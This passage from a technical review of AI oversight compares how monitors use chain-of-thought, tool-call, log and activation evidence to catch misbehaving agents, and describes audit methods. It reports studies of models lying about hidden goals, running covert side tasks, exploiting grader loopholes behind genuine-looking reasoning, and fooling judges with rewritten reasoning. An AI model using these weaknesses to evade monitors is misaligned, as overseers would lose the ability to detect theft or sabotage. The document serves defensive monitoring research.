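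A weak baseline can make a channel look more valuable than it is. Llama's multiple-choice gain was 0.060 when the output side included only the text of the chosen option, but fell to 0.039 when the researchers added the model's explanation. A baseline can also be too strong. On the first task, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so the output-side classifier may have memorised some of them. The company should keep all runs of the same task in either the training set or the test set, or its text monitor may learn to recognise tasks instead of theft.

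### Does the monitor need the original run?

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a company would lose by keeping its agents' transcripts but not their activations. The monitor is the watched model itself with a small set of added weights, which switch on only after the interaction has ended. It then answers a yes-or-no question using the model's internal state from the interaction, across all layers and tokens.

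The researchers used two tasks. In the sycophancy task, a model judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, and the user hinted at an answer. In the code-review task, an agent accepted or rejected a proposed software change, and the retrieved text contained a planted note saying that a human had already approved the change. The model answered with a single letter and no chain of thought. The researchers ran each case with and without the hint or note, and kept the cases in which the model gave the answer it was pushed towards. The monitor had to identify which of these answers would have been different without the hint or note.

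The researchers trained one monitor on the internal state of the original run and three others on copies with a different internal state: a paraphrase, a version with the same words in a different chat format, and a word-for-word replay under a new system prompt. Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. The researchers repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds and data splits, and the table gives the mean AUROCs.

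| What the monitor used | Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-12B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-31B | Code review, Qwen3-14B | Code review, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original run, no monitor training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Answer margin only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
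| Different chat format | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Replay, new system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The monitor trained on the original run beat the strongest copy in every column, but by at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B on the sycophancy task, the 95% confidence interval for this advantage includes zero. The paraphrase did worse than the original by 0.067 to 0.102 on the sycophancy task, so the exact wording mattered much more than the exact computation.

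The answer margin is the difference between the log-probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers, and it requires no trained monitor. It was a strong baseline for sycophancy. In code review, it was close to chance for Qwen3-14B and beat the trained monitor for Gemma-4-12B, although its advantage there could be due to chance. The two larger models are missing from the code-review task because they accepted or rejected almost everything.

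The 0.014 gain measures the value of the original run, not how much activations add to text. All the trained monitors, including those for the copies, read activations from the watched model, so the experiment doesn't show how well a separate model would have done with the text alone. For the company, running an old transcript through the same model again recovers most of what a monitor can use. The researchers rebuilt the "original" state this way from the exact tokens, after checking on Qwen3-14B that the live state gave almost identical results.

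Oldfield and colleagues tested whether the advantage was small because the monitor couldn't read purely internal information. They added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations two thirds of the way through the network, with either a positive or a negative sign. Monitors learned to report the sign even though the text contained no clue to it. The monitors can therefore read at least some purely internal information, though a fixed vector is probably easier to detect than a model's reason for changing its answer.

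The original run helped more when paraphrasing the anecdote changed the answer that the model gave without the hint, and so changed the correct label. This happened in about 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test examples. Every monitor did worse on these examples, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitor trained on the original run had the highest mean score on them for all four models, often with a much larger lead than it had overall. A developer can find such cases by running paraphrased prompts and seeing where the behaviour changes.

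### Deception that never reaches the text

Probes look more valuable when the monitored model has information that it doesn't write down. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on FIBS, a set of about 163,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false. To monitor an agent, they add a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe compares the model's activations after a supplied answer of "No" with those after a supplied answer of "Yes".

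In the researchers' clearest test, two versions of a model deny having the same hidden goal. One was trained to pursue that goal and is lying, while the other is telling the truth. The researchers removed the chain of thought, so the transcripts had the same structure and gave a text monitor no way to tell the two versions apart. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, detecting 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate.

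The probe's results varied more across all eight models with hidden goals. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last, with a median of 0.908. A simpler method, which compares the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" when the model is asked whether it responded truthfully, did equally well, with a median of 0.913. The company therefore wouldn't necessarily need a probe to get the evidence missing from the transcript.

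A probe of this kind can detect a lie only if the model believes it is lying. One model promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and behaved normally with free users. At the same threshold, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials in enterprise conversations and 2% in free ones, where the model may not have regarded the goal as its own. *Did you lie?* (2026) also raises the concern that test models in general may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

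Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on agents that carried out a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on the two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. The gap was much wider at a 1% false positive rate. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe's detection rate on steps from the start of the side task onwards was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor running on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

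Part of the probes' lead may come from the text monitors having less information. The text monitors read neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, whereas the probes read activations from the agent's own context, which probably still included the instruction to carry out the side task. Text monitors from commercial providers also did badly because the providers blocked many requests. The result shows that a probe can beat a text monitor that reads only actions, but it doesn't measure what a probe would add to a monitor that also reads the chain of thought.

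*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) comes closer to measuring a gain. The researchers tried to predict which of 1,710 requests to collude an agent would go along with, and it went along with 286. A classifier on the agent's internal state had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for one that used the framing, the date of the request and the agent's earlier behaviour instead. Among requests made on the same date, the internal state raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83. The agent's chat replies were almost useless for prediction, since they expressed agreement in 7% of the cases where it went along and 10% of those where it didn't.

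### Why the findings differ

A small average gain can come from a large gain on rare cases. The AUROC is an average over the bad runs. If 3% of them leave no trace in the text, a text monitor scores 0.5 on those. If a probe raises that to 0.95 and changes nothing else, the overall AUROC rises by 0.03 × 0.45, or 0.0135, which is about the same as the largest advantage that Oldfield and colleagues found. A difference of this size can therefore matter, though this doesn't show that their gain came from such cases.

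*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found a similar pattern in deception detection. Using one probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the researchers matched probes to kinds of deception knowing the results. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) estimates shared, unique and synergistic information for individual examples, which could help a developer find the runs where a channel matters.

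Tasks also differ in how much the text reveals. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), monitors had to pick out the true account of a conversation from a set of alternatives. They closed 99.7% of the gap between their floor and a perfect score with the transcript, and at most 18% with the activations. A transcript is the best record of what happened in a conversation, while activations have an advantage in judging whether a denial is sincere.

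Other comparisons are just as mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Parrack and colleagues (2025) among the studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors on many tasks. They also cite Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), where access to a model's internals didn't help an AI agent that audits other models. Some negative results may reflect the probe, since a channel can seem uninformative when the monitor reading it is too simple. An earlier study found probes ineffective on most of the same hidden-goal models that the FIBS probes later classified well. On Kimi K3, an average of linear probes, each reading a single token, had an AUROC of 0.89 for hidden side tasks, while probes that read many layers and tokens together reached 0.98.

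### What a chain of thought reveals about the output

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* gives an upper limit on how much accuracy a monitor can gain from the chain of thought. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and Y the label for whether the output is bad. An ideal monitor that already has X can gain at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)) in accuracy from Z, where I(Y;Z|X) is the information that Z adds about Y beyond X. If Z adds no information about Y, no monitor can gain from it. The limit is useful mainly for ruling a channel out, because it is loose: 0.03 bits would allow a gain of up to 20 percentage points.

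Reasoning can predict the output closely and still be useless to a monitor. The agent might discuss every function name in its backup script without mentioning the upload. The paper separates the two kinds of information:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The left side is all the information the reasoning gives about the output. Only the first term on the right concerns whether the output is bad, and the function names count toward the second term.

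If the label depends only on the prompt and the output, as this analysis assumes, an ideal monitor that already reads the output gains nothing from the chain of thought. A real monitor can still benefit from it, because a plan in plain words is easier to understand than an obfuscated script. Some labels, such as whether the agent intended harm, also depend on more than the prompt and the output.

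If a chain of thought seems to add nothing, the monitor may be making one of two errors. It may fail to work out what output the reasoning leads to, which the paper calls an information gap. A monitor that models the watched model better would reduce this gap, and using the watched model itself as the monitor would remove it. The monitor may instead predict the output correctly but misjudge whether it is bad, which is an elicitation error. A more capable monitor or a clearer definition of bad behaviour should help with this second error.

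The gain can also shrink as the monitored model changes. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on tasks with a loophole, such as a maths grader that accepted any negative number. On the maths task and a theorem-formalising task, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though training put no pressure on the reasoning. The models wrote solutions that looked genuine, then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. Rewarding them for passing the monitor made this worse.

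An additional reward kept the reasoning informative. It was highest when an output was much more probable given its own chain of thought than given other chains of thought for the same prompt. The monitor's accuracy stayed high on the coding and maths tasks, but the effect was weaker on the theorems. On the coding task, the reasoning scored 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how completely it covered the steps to the answer, compared with 0.81 after training on the task reward alone.

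A model could also earn this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. In a stress test, the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. Such copies add no information for a monitor that already reads the output. A developer who changes how the watched model is trained should therefore remeasure the gain against a baseline that includes the output.

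### Keep, drop or replace

The company should measure the gain at the false positive rate it intends to use, and separately for each type of serious incident. It should also compare individual runs. Suppose that, on 100 bad runs, adding the log lets the monitor catch 7 it used to miss but makes it miss 3 it used to catch. The catch rate rises by 4 points, but a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if the log made no difference. A gain of 15 runs with no losses would be convincing. If a type of incident is too rare to test this way, the company has to construct more examples of it.

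| Channel alone | Gain over the other channels | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | Clear, overall or for one serious type of incident | Keep it |
| At chance | Clear when one monitor reads the channels together | Keep it, and read it jointly |
| Better than chance | None, with strong monitors on both sides | Drop it, unless it serves as a backup or a check against tampering |
| At chance | None | Try a stronger monitor, then replace the channel or drop it |

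A backup channel is worth keeping only if it would still work when the main channel fails. The shell history repeats the tool calls, so it would fail along with them. A backup channel should also have its own monitor, because a monitor that reads all the channels together may never learn to use a redundant one.

Replacing a channel can mean changing how the company obtains or reads the evidence. The company could replace a log the agent can edit with one outside the agent's control, or a linear probe with one that reads many layers. If storing activations is too expensive, the company could replay suspicious transcripts through the model. If asking the model directly works as well as a probe, the company could do that instead.

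If adding the log gives a clear gain in these tests but the company's joint monitor catches no more runs with the log than without it, the monitor is neglecting the log.

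## Testing which channels a monitor uses

A developer can test whether a finished monitor uses a channel by blanking the channel, swapping it for the same channel from another run, making it contradict another channel, or training a new monitor without it. These tests measure different things and can give different results for the same monitor. Each can also mislead in a known way, and researchers have studied these problems mostly in networks that classify images or tables.

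### Blanking a channel

The company blanks the system log by replacing every log with an empty one (or with average values, if the monitor reads numbers). It leaves the other channels unchanged. The fall in the catch rate is an estimate of how much the monitor relies on the log. The test takes only one more pass over the test runs.

A monitor may fail when the log is removed because the input is unfamiliar, since it has probably never seen a run without one. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in an image classifier. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour cut the classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so the damaged images still contained most of the useful information, and most of the fall came from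 the unfamiliar input.

Blanking can also push the verdicts in one direction, an effect called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" after irrelevant parts of the scan were masked, although the tumour was still visible. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that some image networks seem to base their predictions on the pattern of the masking. A monitor might likewise treat an empty log as a sign that nothing happened, or as a sign of tampering.

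Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on blanked and on intact inputs. They correct it by fitting a linear transformation of the model's outputs, so that its predictions on blanked inputs match those on intact ones. For a monitor that returns a single score, this correction amounts to moving the threshold. After blanking, the company should reset the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of harmless runs as before. Resetting the threshold removes a general shift in the scores, but it can't help if blanking has changed their order.

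### Swapping it with another run's

In a swap test, the company gives each run the log of another run, so the monitor reads only real logs. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) introduced this test for whole channels. Its score for a channel is the model's accuracy on intact examples minus its average accuracy when that channel comes from randomly chosen examples. Dividing the score by the model's accuracy makes it comparable across models.

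The test revealed neglect that the accuracy figures had not shown. CSS, a system that answers questions about photographs, was the most accurate of three that Gat and colleagues tested on a benchmark designed to penalise guessing from the question alone. But on yes-or-no questions, it was right 83.1% of the time with the correct photograph and 82.5% with a random one. The researchers traced its lead to extra training examples, which had changed the balance of yes and no answers. When they trained an older model with the same mix of answers, without altering the images or questions, its overall accuracy came within half a point of CSS's.

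Random swaps can create impossible cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that receives both sex and pregnancy status and, after a swap, has to make predictions for pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children. In the company's case, a run that repaired a backup script might be paired with the log of a run that updated a website. The monitor could flag the run because the records don't match, which would be weak evidence of how it uses the log on real runs.

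This problem tends to make correlated inputs look too important. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten inputs, two of them strongly correlated. In random forests and neural networks, those two ranked above three other inputs that had the same true effect, while in linear models all five ranked equally.

The usual remedy is to restrict the swaps. Borgonovo and colleagues predict each input from the others and shuffle only the part the prediction doesn't explain. The company could approximate this by swapping logs only between runs of the same task with similar tool calls. Closer matches bring the test nearer to measuring only what the log adds to the other channels.

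The effect of a swap also depends on whether the new log comes from a bad run or a harmless one. If a bad run receives the log of another theft, the monitor should still flag it, but a log from a harmless run removes the evidence. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that swaps within a class and swaps between classes can have opposite effects, which cancel in the overall score. The company should therefore report the two kinds of swap separately.

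### Making two channels disagree

A conflict test shows whether a monitor's verdict follows the reasoning or the log. Some runs pair innocent reasoning with a log that shows a theft, and others pair suspicious reasoning with a harmless log. A monitor that flags both can act on either channel alone. If it flags only the runs with suspicious reasoning, it is following the reasoning. If it flags neither, it may need both channels to look suspicious.

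*Tri-PvP*, the study of conflicting text, images and audio mentioned earlier, is a large test of this kind. Its researchers wrote 2,000 sets of three incompatible answers about animals, emotions, environments and music. In one set, for instance, the image might indicate a dog, the audio a cat and the text a bird. The image was either a photograph or a picture of a written sentence, and the audio was either a real recording or a spoken sentence, which gave four versions of each set, or 8,000 cases. The questions were open-ended and avoided words such as "see" and "hear", which might have favoured one channel.

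In tests of five models, following the image was the most common result in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and version, often in more than 60% of cases. Audio usually had the least influence. No channel was more reliable than another, so the best response was to point out the conflict, but most models rarely did.

The form of the evidence changed the size of the bias. With spoken sentences as audio, Qwen2.5 followed the image alone in 49.7% of cases when the image was a photograph, but in only 12.7% when it was a written sentence. The order of the inputs also mattered. When all three channels contained sentences, Gemma4 followed the image in 75.9% of cases if the image came first, 17.4% if it came in the middle and 46.1% if it came last. A developer who tests only one order could therefore mistake an effect of position for a preference between channels. On average across all six orders,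 both models still followed the image most often.

Linear probes could detect these biases in the early layers of the two models, using the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. The best image probes for Qwen2.5 reached about 80% accuracy on cases with photographs, where chance is 50%. For Gemma4 with real recordings, the audio probes stayed close to chance, and the model almost never followed the audio in those cases. Detecting a bias in an early layer doesn't show that the layer causes it, since the probe may be detecting some feature of the case that predicts the outcome.

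A conflict test can also make a channel look preferred when it is only easier to interpret. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how hard it was to work out an object's colour from an image and from a text. They gave each model one channel at a time and measured its uncertainty as the entropy of its answer (how widely it spread probability over the possible answers). When the image and text conflicted, all six models became less likely to follow the text as their uncertainty from the text rose relative to their uncertainty from the image.

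Zhang and colleagues therefore define a model's preference by its balance point, the difference in uncertainty at which it follows each channel half the time. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because these images were easier for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images, since it still followed them when the text was considerably easier. A blatant plan in the reasoning paired with a subtle transfer in the log would be a poor conflict test for a monitor. The company should choose pairs whose two sides are about equally clear to the single-channel monitors from the previous section.

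Even a fair conflict test measures preference, meaning which channel the monitor follows when channels disagree. This can differ from which channels it relies on in ordinary runs. A long dispute about image classifiers shows how hard it is to infer reliance from preference. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used images that combined one object's shape with another's surface texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named one of the two categories, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and the network VGG-16 chose it 17.2% of the time.

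Burgert, Stoll and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) by removing one cue at a time from ordinary images. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they scrambled local shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that scrambling might destroy more information than smoothing. They measured how much each alteration reduced the differences between categories and compared alterations that reduced them equally. In this comparison, all five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy when texture was removed than when shape was distorted. They also distorted shape differently, so the matching may not explain the whole reversal.

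The same objection applies to monitors. If blanking the reasoning lowers the monitor's score by 55 points and blanking the log lowers it by 5, the reasoning may simply contain more evidence. The company needs to know how well a monitor could do without each channel, and it can learn this only by training a monitor without that channel.

### Retraining without a channel, and removing several at once

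In the retraining test, the company trains a new monitor without the channel, as it did to measure the channel's gain. This monitor has learned to work without the channel, so its input is familiar. Its catch rate shows how much evidence a monitor of that design can get from the remaining channels. For a prompted monitor, the nearest equivalent is to rewrite the instructions to cover only the remaining channels, so they don't tell the model to expect a missing log.

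However, the new monitor is a different model and may use the remaining channels in ways the old one doesn't. The retraining test alone is therefore little evidence about the old monitor and has to be combined with a test of that monitor. Training results also vary by chance, so Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition and averaged their results.

A small calculation shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose a linear monitor predicts the severity of an incident as x1 + x2, where the two channels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Formulas from Hooker and Mentch give the results for swapping and retraining, and the other results follow from the same model.

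| Test | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---:|
| Replace x1 with its average | 1.00 |
| Swap x1 with that of a random run | 2.00 |
| Swap x1 with that of a run with the same x2 | 0.38 |
| Retrain without x1 | 0.19 |
| Retrain without x1 and x2 | 3.80 |

Blanking and random swapping give high figures because the monitor's weight on x2 stays at 1. Retraining without x1 raises that weight to 1.9, so x2 makes up for most of what x1 provided. By symmetry, retraining without x2 also adds only 0.19. Removing both channels adds 3.80, ten times the sum of the two separate increases, so a developer who retrained without one channel at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

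Blanking a channel can fail to show that a monitor uses it. Suppose a monitor flags a run if either the reasoning or the tool calls mention copying the database. In most bad runs both do, so blanking only one rarely changes whether the monitor flags the run.

| Channels blanked | Catch rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 90% |
| Reasoning | 88% |
| Tool calls | 87% |
| Reasoning and tool calls | 30% |

The monitor uses both channels, but only the last row shows this, so the company has to test combinations. With four channels, there are 15 non-empty subsets to leave in place, including the full set. Blanking the rest in each case takes 15 passes over the test runs, which is usually practical for a probe or a small classifier. Retraining five times for every subset would take 75 training runs. The company would need fewer if it blanked every combination first and retrained only for those where the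 catch rate falls sharply, because there the monitor may be failing to use the channels that remain.

### The conditional utilisation rate

*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) uses blanking to measure how much each channel contributes when the other is present. The networks it studies have two branches, one for channel m0 and one for m1. A fusion module passes information between the branches at several layers. Each branch makes its own prediction, and the network's output is the average of the two.

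Let A(f0) be the test accuracy of the m0 branch when it receives information from both channels. To cut it off from m1, the researchers replace the features that the fusion modules receive from m1 with their averages over the training set. Let A(f0′) be the accuracy of the same branch after this change, and define A(f1) and A(f1′) in the same way for the m1 branch. The conditional utilisation rates are:

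u(m1|m0) = (A(f0) − A(f0′)) / A(f0)

u(m0|m1) = (A(f1) − A(f1′)) / A(f1)

For example, if the m0 branch is 80% accurate with help from m1 and 60% accurate without it, u(m1|m0) is 0.25. The imbalance is u(m1|m0) − u(m0|m1). A value near zero means the two branches depend on each other about equally, and a value near 1 or −1 means only one channel is helping the other.

One of their networks recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth video. Its colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth features (a utilisation rate of 0.63 for depth given colour), while its depth branch lost only about 1% without the colour features (a rate of 0.01 for colour given depth).

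To check that this wasn't specific to one network, Wu and colleagues trained many networks with different learning rates and random starting weights. They trained 80 on pairs of coloured and grey digits, 27 on front and rear views of 3D objects, and 60 on the gestures. The average imbalance was about 0.3 in size for the digits, 0.1 for the objects and 0.4 for the gestures.

In another test, networks received two copies of the same channel. The average imbalance was about zero, but individual networks still relied heavily on one copy or the other. So if a single network relies more on one channel, that doesn't prove the channel is better.

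The clearest evidence of harm came from the digits, where colour predicted the answer almost perfectly in training but poorly in testing. A network trained only on the grey images scored 99.1%, while the joint network scored 45.3%. Part of that gap arises because the joint network averages the predictions of its two branches, and the colour branch would do badly however well the grey branch had learned. On the objects and gestures, the joint networks did slightly better than the best single-channel networks, despite the imbalance.

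Penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many weights to zero, made the imbalance worse on the 3D objects. Developers often use such penalties to prevent overfitting, so the company should repeat the audit after changing one.

The exact definition requires a network with separate branches, and accuracy is a poor measure when bad runs are rare. If 1% of runs are bad, a monitor that labels every run harmless is 99% accurate. For most monitors, it is more practical to measure the relative fall in the catch rate at a fixed false positive rate.

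### Attention weights and stated reasons

A monitor's attention weights can be misleading about which channels it uses. At each attention step, a language model assigns weights to earlier positions in the text, multiplies the vector stored at each position by its weight and adds up the results, so a large weight on a small vector contributes little. If the log gets a weight of 0.9 and its vector has length 0.01, it contributes 0.009, while reasoning with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.1. Later layers may also cancel or fail to use the information an earlier layer picked up.

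The result depends on how the developer adds up the weights as well. *OmniTrace* (2026) compared attention with the seconds of video that people had marked as evidence for a model's statements. Counting only the position with the highest weight for each word agreed with the human marks no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52. Adding up all the weight on each second raised it to 0.60. A second of video takes up hundreds of positions, so no single one stands out, and a system log thousands of tokens long could have the same problem. (Human marks are an imperfect standard too, since the model may have used something else.)

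*Listening or Reading?* (2025) uses value zeroing to compare a translation model's use of speech and text, and describes it as more reliable than attention weights. Value zeroing sets the vector at a position to zero and measures how the model's internal representations change. This is closer to blanking, but a change in those representations doesn't always change the verdict.

A monitor's own explanation does not reliably show which channels it used. It might cite a suspicious upload in the log even if it based its verdict only on the monitored model's reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies language models as judges, reviews earlier experiments in which models relied on hints but did not mention them in their stated reasoning.

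A second model can't easily check the explanation either. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language models rated other models' explanations for denying a request and gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. The ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.56. If a monitor cites the log, the company can instead test the explanation by blanking the log and seeing whether the verdict changes.

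### An audit at a 1% false positive rate

Suppose the company audits a joint monitor that reads the chain of thought, tool calls, system log and activations. The company tests the monitor on 200 bad runs and 2,000 harmless ones, none of them from its training data. In each condition, the company sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 20 of the harmless runs, or 1%. The results are invented, and the last column gives 95% confidence intervals.

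| Condition | Bad runs caught | Catch rate | Interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint monitor, all channels | 180 | 90% | 85–93% |
| Joint monitor, chain of thought blanked | 70 | 35% | 29–42% |
| New monitor, trained without the chain of thought | 140 | 70% | 63–76% |

Blanking the chain of thought lowers the joint monitor's catch rate by 55 points, or 61% of its original rate. The new monitor catches 70% with the same remaining channels, so a lack of evidence in those channels doesn't fully explain the drop. The 35-point difference between the last two rows reflects evidence that the joint monitor could have used but did not.

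Some of that difference could still come from the unfamiliar input. In the experiment with damaged images, the gap between the original network and the retrained one was 63 points, although nobody had shown that the original was ignoring any of its input. The company can check by replacing the chain of thought in each run with one from a harmless run of the same task, which is a normal input for the monitor. If the catch rate is then about 38%, the empty field can't be the main cause. If it rises to 65%, the joint monitor was using the other channels, and the unfamiliar blank had lowered its catch rate.

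The company should use the same 200 bad runs in every condition, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. This also narrows the confidence interval, because the company can count the runs on which the two monitors disagree.

| | New monitor catches | New monitor misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blanked joint monitor catches | 65 | 5 |
| Blanked joint monitor misses | 75 | 55 |

The difference is (75 − 5)/200, or 35 points. Its standard error is √(75 + 5 − 70²/200)/200, or 3.7 points, which gives an interval of 28 to 42 points. With a separate set of 200 runs for each monitor, the interval would be 26 to 44.

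Using the same runs for both conditions helps more when the effect is small. If blanking the log lowers the catch rate from 90% to 86%, two separate sets of runs would give an interval for the drop of −2 to 10 points, which includes zero. On the same runs, the monitor might miss 9 that it caught with the log and catch 1 that it missed with the log, which would give an interval of 1 to 7 points.

These intervals account only for the choice of bad runs. They leave out uncertainty in the threshold, which is based on 20 false alarms, so the true false positive rate could be from about 0.6% to 1.5%. They also leave out variation between training runs of the new monitor.

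Finally, the company can run the new monitor on the 20 bad runs that the joint monitor misses even with all its channels. If the new monitor catches 12 of them at the same false positive rate, the joint monitor is already missing thefts because it ignores some of its evidence. If the new monitor catches none, ignoring that evidence isn't causing these misses, but the joint monitor would still miss many of the thefts it now catches if the agent stopped writing down its plans.

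## What language-model monitors do with reasoning and actions

A prompted monitor usually reads an agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results as one long text. OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations suggest that the reasoning is the most useful part. Two studies from January 2026 suggest that it can also make a monitor disregard evidence in the tool calls and results.

### Monitors that do better with less

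*How does information access affect LLM monitors* compared monitors that saw only the agent's tool calls, only its chain of thought, both, or the full transcript. The researchers tested eight combinations of monitor and environment, across three environments. Restricted access beat full access in seven of the eight. Of the four levels of access, seeing only the tool calls was the worst in five combinations and the best in none.

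The full transcript contains everything in the restricted versions, so a monitor that does worse with the full transcript is using the evidence poorly.

These counts are better evidence that actions alone are a poor basis for monitoring than that full access does harm. If only chance separated the four levels, one of the three restricted levels would still come first in six of the eight combinations on average, and in seven or more about 37% of the time. Action-only monitoring would come last in five or more combinations only about 3% of the time. Both percentages treat the combinations as independent, which is generous because they share environments.

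The researchers attribute the harm to the monitor treating an agent's conduct as authorised because the agent describes it openly. Suppose the backup agent writes that it will copy the customer database to an outside server, and then does so. The reasoning matches the tool calls and nothing looks hidden, so the monitor may conclude that the agent is following instructions. But whether anyone authorised the copy depends on what the user asked for, which the monitor can't establish from the agent's reasoning. In an audit, a monitor with this problem would catch more when the company blanks the reasoning.

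One remedy splits the work between two models. The first reads the transcript and picks out excerpts that might indicate misbehaviour, and the second judges only those excerpts. In one setting, this raised the catch rate by 16.8 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate, which would mean catching about 34 more of every 200 bad runs. The method didn't help in every setting.

Extraction adds a step where evidence can get lost. If the extractor passes on the decisive evidence in 90% of bad runs and the judge flags 90% of those, the pair catches 81%, so a single monitor that catches 85% would do better. Excerpts also lose context. An upload to an unfamiliar address may look suspicious only next to a line of reasoning that names a different address, and an extractor that considers each passage separately may keep neither. The company could ask the extractor for excerpts from every channel,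 and for the tool call that each passage of reasoning refers to.

Models also don't always act on evidence that they have singled out. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested language models that judge factual claims. In one condition, the judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave its verdict with that list available. When it gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, it had usually already listed the evidence against that verdict. The study tested judges of claims rather than of agents, and the same model listed the evidence and gave the verdict. A separate judge might do better, but the company should still remove the incriminating excerpts and test whether the judge's verdicts change.

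### Changing the reasoning and nothing else

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) applies the logic of a swap test to the chain of thought. The researchers took 800 recorded runs of web agents, covering 659 tasks such as booking and shopping. They rewrote the agents' reasoning but left every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models that accept both text and images then judged whether the agent had completed its task. Rewriting the reasoning can't change whether the task succeeded, so a judge that relied on the actions and screenshots would keep its verdict.

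The paper uses "false positive" to mean a failed run that the judge accepts as a success. The terms are reversed for a safety monitor, where this error would be a miss, so "false approval" is a clearer name here.

In one run, the user wanted a hotel from 30 March and the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the run because of the wrong date when it was given the agent's original reasoning. It approved the same run when it was given the rewritten reasoning, although the wrong click was still in the record.

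The table shows results for four of the judges under the rewriting that misled judges most on average. F1 is a common measure of accuracy that combines precision (the share of approved runs that succeeded) with recall (the share of successful runs that the judge approved).

| Judge | F1, original reasoning | False approvals, original reasoning | Rise after rewriting | Rise with a warning prompt |
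|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 0.865 | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.855 | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.850 | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.806 | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |

After the rewriting, GPT-4o approved about 56% of failed runs, almost double its earlier rate, and reversed 42% of its correct rejections. Two other judges, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GLM-4.1V, also approved more than half of the failed runs.

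Trouble reading screenshots explains only part of the effect. GPT-4o's false approvals still rose by 17.5 points when written captions replaced the screenshots. The judge often accepted the agent's account even though the contrary evidence was in plain text.

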